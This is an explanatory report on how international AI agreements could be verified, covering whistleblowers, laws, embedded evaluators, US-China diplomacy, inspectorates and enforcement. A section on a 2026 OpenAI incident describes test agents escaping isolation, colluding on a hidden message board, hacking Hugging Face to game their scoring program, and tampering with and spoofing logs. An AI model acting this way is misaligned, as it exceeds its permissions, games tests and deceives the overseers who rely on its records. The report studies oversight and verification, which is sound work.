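Scher considers the idea cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator, and a calculation shows one reason. Suppose a company has 1,254 technical staff, 30 of whom work on a secret project, and inspectors choose five people at random to sign. The chance that at least one of them knows about the project is:

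1 − (1 − 30/1,254)^5 ≈ 11 percent

Signers who didn't know about the secret work would be telling the truth as they knew it. Inspectors would need about 120 signatures for a 95 percent chance of including one of the 30 people who did know, and that person could still lie. If the company chose the signers, it could leave out all 30. Signed statements might work better against an ordinary company than against a state, because a manager who might go to prison for a false signature has a reason to ask questions before signing.

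Resident auditors would work at the organization full time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who is there every day can notice that a team has moved to another floor or that a routine meeting has stopped, which a visitor would probably miss. But Scher would place auditors only in selected organizations that had declared themselves, so the auditors could not watch an undeclared laboratory.

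### The law in late 2026

Whistleblowers have some legal protection in the United States, but it was not designed for international inspection. Federal law protects workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers specifically. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an American official or a lawyer when they suspect a violation of law, but it does not mention foreign inspectors.

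California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on an undisclosed training run might not be one of them, and the run might be neither dangerous nor illegal. If so, telling an inspector about the run could breach the engineer's contract.

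The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects people who report inside their organization or to the authorities and, under certain conditions, those who go public. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

Classification overrides much of this. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. In the United States, a person who gives national defense secrets to a foreign inspector can go to prison. Intelligence employees can report wrongdoing to inspectors general or congressional committees, but these belong to the same state that may be breaking the agreement. Scher points out that American law classifies information about nuclear weapon design automatically, without an official marking it secret. If a government treated advanced AI research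 the same way, a whistleblower could break the law by describing an ordinary day's work. An agreement would therefore need national laws that allow employees to speak to inspectors.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require documents and other information directly from providers of general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers.

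These powers are strong for models that companies sell in Europe but weaker for secret projects. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, or to research and testing before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a model and kept it for its own researchers could argue that the act did not cover it. The Commission also has to suspect that such a model exists before it can ask about it.

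American authorities have begun investigating AI companies under more general laws. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide probe. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages that the company would not show a voluntary evaluator. But lawsuits are slow, and California's began after some of the trouble was public.

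### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders had a chance to examine a company's internal evidence in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems. In July, the agents broke out of their isolated test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research to investigate.

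*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI first offered two days, then invited the team back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

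Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

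The team could not have read all of this unaided. If all three had read messages for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had 144 hours, or about seven seconds per message:

144 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 70,000 ≈ 7.4 seconds

The investigators therefore relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that this model was one of those that had taken part in the hacking. The investigators did not notice it lying to them but were not confident they would have caught it. Greenblatt complained that its analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk says the biggest problem was that the AI readers too easily accepted the reasoning of the agents they were studying.

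Some of the evidence was also false. Greenblatt writes that the agents tried to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze, reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. The agents under investigation could have altered the files without any manager's knowledge, whereas investigators of a human program worry that managers have altered them.

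OpenAI also decided which period the team could study, which the report gives as June 26 to July 13. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined the incident as July 7 to 13. According to the Indian Express, the agents' hacking had gone on for two months before anyone noticed. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole period, but in less depth than METR's report, so outsiders had to rely mainly on the company for information about the earlier weeks.

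The investigation was a good test of whether outsiders can reconstruct an event from internal records when the company wants their help. It was not a search for undisclosed work, because OpenAI had already announced the attack. The case suggests that a company may not know what is in its own records, since OpenAI had been storing evidence of the hacking before it realized the hacking was happening. A declaration based on what managers knew in June would have been incomplete even if every manager had been honest.

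METR had asked for more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let outside experts run the models involved and analyze their training data to find out where the behavior came from.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to using independent external auditors. The promises and the accord are voluntary.

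The companies have carried them out very differently. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says the company encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

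On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements' terms are narrower than what Altman promised.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models work against their developers | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
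| METR | A search for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, plus a planned test of its monitoring | The search covers that one run |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own safety tests | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

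Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and receive scores. Within the chosen run, METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

Contact with staff is especially restricted. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a secret project would be unlikely to approach the team under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the arrangements to deepen.

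Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can report when OpenAI declines to confirm a point and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

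Such limits have some justification. An evaluator with full access could leak anything it reads, and the NDTV report quotes a source who said that information relevant to a model's risks is sometimes the company's most valuable secret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the deal. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it was unfavorable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). But Apollo may have no way to tell whether a file is missing for security reasons or because it would embarrass OpenAI.

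By early December, the programs had produced more information about their terms than about the models. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Nightingale researchers had warned that the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

The auditors promised in the accord were not yet clearly separate from these pilots. OpenAI describes its four assessments as independent reviews of its safety controls and counts them toward its commitments. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce takes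 no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

### Would evaluators find an undisclosed project?

An evaluator who receives the records of one training run can check what the company says about that run. To find another run, the evaluator would need the job schedules for all the company's chips, its purchasing records and the freedom to talk to anyone. None of the published OpenAI terms describes such access. Assessors at OpenAI are in much the same position as nuclear inspectors before 1991, who measured the material at declared plants.

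METR has a better chance of finding a secret project at Anthropic, because its staff work in the building, use internal tools and may hear about a project from someone sitting nearby. But their access resembles that of the risk assessment teams, so METR could also miss a project that managers had hidden from those teams.

Evaluators may also be unable to tell the public what they find. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. It can report those results to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The reports could help the board discover something managers had concealed, but another government would learn nothing from them.

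External auditors could miss a secret project because an audit of safety controls tests whether the company follows its procedures, and the project may never go through them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments and reports at least every three months, covering the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. These are sensible priorities for preventing accidents. An inspector verifying an arms-control agreement would also search for unreported computing, and would want the power to insist on that search.

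The voluntary programs could still make secrecy harder. A company that hosts evaluators for years has to make sure nothing they see reveals its secret project, and each refusal to give them access can become public. Transluce, for example, plans to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. A single refusal could have many innocent explanations, but repeated refusals about the same group of chips would give a government with legal powers a reason to ask its own questions.

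### When AI systems do the research

All these methods assume that people do most of the work. If AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects, a violator would need fewer employees and could choose the most loyal ones. If automation cut the secret group in the earlier example from 30 people to five, the chance that a random selection of 120 employees would include at least one of them would fall from 95 percent to about 40 percent. By Grimes's method, the chance of a leak, if small to begin with, would also fall to roughly a sixth of its original value.

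Baker and colleagues think some people would remain, because somebody has to give the orders, build and repair the data center, and supervise the systems. But a repair technician may know only that the machines are running, so losing the engineers would mean losing the witnesses who understood what the machines were doing.

Inspectors would, however, have far more written evidence, because human researchers settle many things in conversation, while AI agents exchange text and often write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages, including discussions of whether one agent should fail its own test to help the others. Inspectors could search such records for prohibited research without raising the objections that reading every employee's mail would.

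Scher therefore proposes automated review of code and of the text that AI systems read and write. The program would report only suspected violations to a human, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the program had seen all the text and that nobody had disguised the work or tricked the program. METR's experience at OpenAI shows that ruling out disguise and trickery is difficult even with a cooperative host.

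The owner also keeps control of the logs. A person who quits or defects takes some knowledge with them, but an owner can erase an AI agent's records and memory together. Inspectors could prevent this at declared data centers by requiring a fingerprint of each record as the machines create it. They could not do so at a hidden site. Scher considers unknown data centers the hardest problem, because capable AI systems could plan and run the experiments there.

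Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could replace the lost human witnesses by requiring developers to train their automated researchers to refuse and report prohibited work. A violator could remove or omit that training, but a person would probably have to do so, and that person could become a whistleblower.

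## Who would inspect AI programs, and what would follow an unclear finding?

In December 2026, there were no international inspectors to whom an engineer could report a secret AI training run. No published agreement gives foreign or international inspectors a right to enter AI facilities. American companies admit outside evaluators by choice, and the European Commission's powers do not cover military projects.

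### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have the most advanced AI, so an inspection agreement would achieve little without them. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After their Beijing summit in May, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported in September that little progress had followed.

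At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on its risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's summary of the summit, whose passage on AI does not mention inspection.

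The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to the American government broadcaster VOA (2026). The Slovenian newspaper Delo raises a more basic problem in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, which is that a government has to know about an incident before it can report it. No American federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Either government might therefore be unable to answer a question it received through the channel.

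Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that officials would use the talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. The result he announced the next day was an agreement between the two leaders that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

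VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the meeting. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained how it would work in practice. Inspectors would have trouble checking it even if it were written down, because an officer who approves a machine's advice without thinking leaves much the same record as one who considers it carefully. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to face severe political obstacles.

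American and Chinese experts had gone somewhat further in September. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for limits on AI near nuclear command systems, human control over serious cyberattacks, and a hotline. Despite the headline, the report does not mention an inspection body, and neither government had endorsed the proposals.

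On November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) took up verification more directly in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that each could check. They consider human oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring, and say all of this needs more research and testing before governments could settle on an arrangement.

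### Rivals, a new body or an existing one

Rival states could inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors from a rival state have a strong motive to find a violation, and their own government is likely to believe them. But they also have a motive to spy, and other countries may doubt what they report. They may also face pressure to find a violation. In 1991, a general reportedly threatened Soviet inspectors' jobs unless they found an American weapons program.

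The Votkinsk example comes from Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in Sweden. They examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties made between 1959 and 2015. The parties inspected each other in 95 percent of bilateral cases. An international institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9 percent of bilateral cases and 47.4 percent of multilateral ones.

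The percentages fit a total of 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms:

58 ÷ 61 ≈ 95 percent

18 ÷ 38 ≈ 47.4 percent

These numbers are small, and with an average of three mechanisms per treaty, many were negotiated together. The analysis came out of a two-day research exercise in April 2026. It shows what negotiators chose, but not which inspectors caught more violations. Even in multilateral treaties, slightly more than half of the mechanisms did not use an institution's inspectors.

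Still, there is a plain reason why larger treaties tend to need an institution. Two countries need one set of arrangements to inspect each other, but if 30 countries all did so in pairs, they would need:

30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435

Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. In their data, institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as rival states did. Remote monitoring would suit data centers, which run all day.

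The IAEA is the obvious existing candidate, since it already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against adding AI to its duties. Its authority is also weakest in the United States and China, where AI inspectors would have the most to do, because both are recognized nuclear powers with only voluntary safeguards agreements. Governments would still have to negotiate new rights for it.

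Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization modeled on the OPCW, which has long experience inspecting private industry. They expect it to struggle to recruit inspectors. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to compete, since 100 inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about the price of 3,300 H100s. Keeping inspectors independent would be harder, because the companies they inspect might later hire them.

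A new body would also need a membership that both the United States and China accept, and the two have been building separate groups. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group concerned with AI supply chains, and signed a declaration with nine of its partners days before the Shenzhen meeting. Each country would see an inspectorate attached to the other's group as partisan.

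A treaty could combine these approaches. MIRI researchers propose one way to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead an executive council, a technical body would coordinate inspections, and each country would keep its own means of checking. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want an AI treaty to protect national technical means. All ten clauses in their data that forbid interference with these means, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, come from bilateral treaties.

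### Inspections without an accuser

Under the Uppsala proposal, a monitoring network would continuously collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud computing patterns and data that companies volunteer. Readings that crossed an agreed limit would automatically trigger an inspection. States could still request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues distrust a system that relies on accusations because governments avoid accusing a country with a powerful protector. The obvious warning is that no member of the chemical weapons treaty has ever requested a challenge inspection. Triggering inspections automatically would also spare governments from revealing their intelligence or taking the blame for a mistaken request. But a powerful protector could still help the inspected country delay entry or block a penalty.

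The proposal leaves open how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose the network checks 1,000 large sites every week and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 percent of checks. The number of false alarms each year would be:

1,000 × 52 × 0.001 = 52

If two sites were breaking the rules and the network caught both, only 2 of 54 alarms, or about 4 percent, would be genuine. A more sensitive trigger might catch smaller violations, but if it raised the error rate to 1 percent, it would produce 520 false alarms. An inspectorate of 100 people, working in teams of ten and spending a week on each alarm, would need every team in the field all year to check them.

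False alarms would cost the owners money too. Chemical challenge inspections may last 84 hours. If inspectors had to stop work at a site with 100,000 chips for that long, and an hour of each chip's time were worth $2, the loss would be:

100,000 × 84 × $2 = $16.8 million

The visits would also expose secrets at innocent sites, and after fifty mistakes, governments might assume that the next alarm was another one.

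Inspectors could avoid some unnecessary visits by asking owners for an explanation before they travel. If owners could show that nine out of ten false alarms were harmless, for example by letting inspectors re-run a sample of the work, about five unnecessary visits a year would remain. About 29 percent of visits (2 in 7) would then find a violation, provided the two violators could not give an equally convincing explanation.

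### The dispute over verifying China

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, rejected the idea in September 2026. He told Fox News that China had already refused to slow its development of advanced AI. He also argued that, unlike in the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, nobody could check whether Beijing was keeping its promises on AI. The Associated Press quotes him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He concluded that an agreement would let China win the contest.

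Sacks is right that inspectors cannot yet reliably determine what a data center's chips are computing. The Cold War supports his argument less well. The United States did not trust the Soviet Union either, yet the two countries developed some of their verification methods together. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped the two sides make progress on arms control.

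Baker gave the strongest reply in 2023, before Sacks raised the objection. He argued that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an incomplete verification system set up early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Scher and Thiergart add that some of the research will take a long time no matter how many people work on it, so it has to start early.

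On this view, verification is impossible in 2026 partly because governments have not prepared for it. Demand for verification tools has since grown. According to Amodo, which builds some of these tools, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

Baker's reply depends on AI development continuing to need thousands of specialized chips. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI requires it. If better methods let a small number of chips do the same work, or if too many existing chips are already missing, Sacks could prove right even after years of preparation.

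Those are technical questions, and tests can help answer them. Engineers can measure how large a computing job can be hidden from a network tap, and inspectors could try to account for every chip in a trial region. Sacks could make his objection testable by saying what size of violation an agreement would have to catch.

How much risk to accept is a political question, and so is whether the United States would admit Chinese inspectors to its data centers. After the Washington summit, Trump said that America is at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Perfect instruments would not remove this objection, because he is worried about losing the lead and not only about Chinese cheating.

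Chinese officials have been more willing to talk, but they have not accepted inspectors. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing conference in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. A social media account linked to Chinese state media set the condition that the United States first show that safety rules worked on its own companies.

Suspicion of the people who propose verification makes compromise even harder. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, reports that Sacks saw the lack of comparable "doomer" groups in China as a sign that someone had manufactured the American campaign for a pause. A person who believes this may not accept the campaigners' test results. But unofficial talks have survived similar distrust. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that "mutual interest, not mutual trust"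 has sustained the institution's dialogue with Chinese experts.

### How quickly inspectors would have to act

Inspectors have to arrive before the host can finish what the inspection is meant to prevent. When plutonium or highly enriched uranium could go straight into a bomb, the IAEA aims to detect any diversion within about a month, because turning the material into weapon parts may take only days or weeks.

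The deadline for AI depends on the limit that governments choose. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent of full speed, H100s would need these times:

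| Size of the run | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 145,000 | 4.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 | 12 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 100 days |

Under the chemical treaty, a host can take five days to open an undeclared site. Inspectors could still interrupt the 100-day run, but the two smallest runs would finish before they got in. A host that breaks the rules can delay them much longer. Iran kept inspectors out of two locations for about seven months in 2020, long enough to complete the 100-day run twice.

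Delays in inspection also do more damage with AI than with nuclear material. If inspectors find a missing container of uranium and remove it, the state no longer has that uranium. But a model is a file that the state can copy before inspectors arrive, so inspectors who deleted one copy could not know whether others remained. Over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second, a 70-gigabyte model takes 70 seconds to copy, and a 1,000-gigabyte model takes about 17 minutes.

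They would therefore do better to look for the preparations. An owner may need months or years to put up a large building and collect the chips, even if the computation takes only days. The MIRI draft follows this logic by banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 156 million seconds, or 5 years

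The same 16 chips could pass 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, in 18 days. Inspectors would also have to find every larger group of chips for the rule to work. At monitored sites, they would need instruments that run continuously, because a visit on request would often come too late.

### Responses to an unclear finding

Inspectors would probably find mostly ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained power reading or a gap in a log. Governments could respond in several ways before anyone had proved a violation.

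| Response | What it could achieve | Cost if the owner is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Clear up an error or a missing record | Some staff time and disclosure |
| Wider access | Show what hardware is present and test past work | Exposure of unrelated secrets |
| Suspension of work on the chips | Prevent a run from finishing during the inquiry | Lost computing time |
| Sanctions | Put pressure on a host that refuses to cooperate | Economic harm and resentment |
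| Force | Destroy a known site | Deaths and possibly war |

Asking for clarification is easy, but the reply may be slow, and a short training run could finish before it arrives. Russia took eight days to answer a formal request under the chemical weapons treaty in 2026. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University warned in January that Chinese officials might need days or longer to agree on a reply in a crisis, and recalled that they did not answer American calls about a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

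Governments could deal with the delay by agreeing in advance that the chips in question would stop until the owner had answered. Suppose *p* is the chance that a violation is taking place, *L* is the loss if governments wrongly do nothing, and *C* is the loss if they wrongly act. Acting is worthwhile if:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If pausing an innocent site does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a violation does 20, a pause is justified when the probability of a violation is above about 5 percent. If acting against an innocent country does 1,000 units of harm, as a military attack might, governments should be more than 98 percent sure of a violation before they act. Inspectors rarely provide that much certainty about a secret program.

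Sanctions are a weaker threat where governments already restrict trade. The United States limits China's access to AI chips and tightened the rules on November 16. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still get under license while China built up its own production. The United States has fewer chips left to withhold as punishment, though it could offer to relax the limits in return for inspections. China also has leverage, as it showed in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. The Security Council could not easily punish either country because both have a veto.

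The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than sanctions. Its overview of enforcement measures lists trade sanctions and visa bans, then "Disrupt ASI development if needed", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If a government refused to stop an ASI project, others could disrupt it only by sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike.

They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and think a halt must cover every country. They estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. A credible threat of force might also make using force unnecessary.

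This makes *L* enormous in the formula, so even a small suspicion could justify an attack. People who do not share MIRI's estimate of the danger will see that as a reason to reject the proposal. A government that shares the estimate must still account for the chance that an attack starts a war between nuclear powers, which would make *C* enormous too. The threat would also be far more credible against a small country than against China or the United States, so enforcement would be unequal.

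Acting on uncertain evidence has also had poor results. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that no longer existed. The bombing of Iran in June 2025 left inspectors unable to track its highly enriched uranium. An attack on a data center could destroy its chips and the records inspectors need, while a copy of the model survives elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks of their plan. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, industry would bear costs, and the plan would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.
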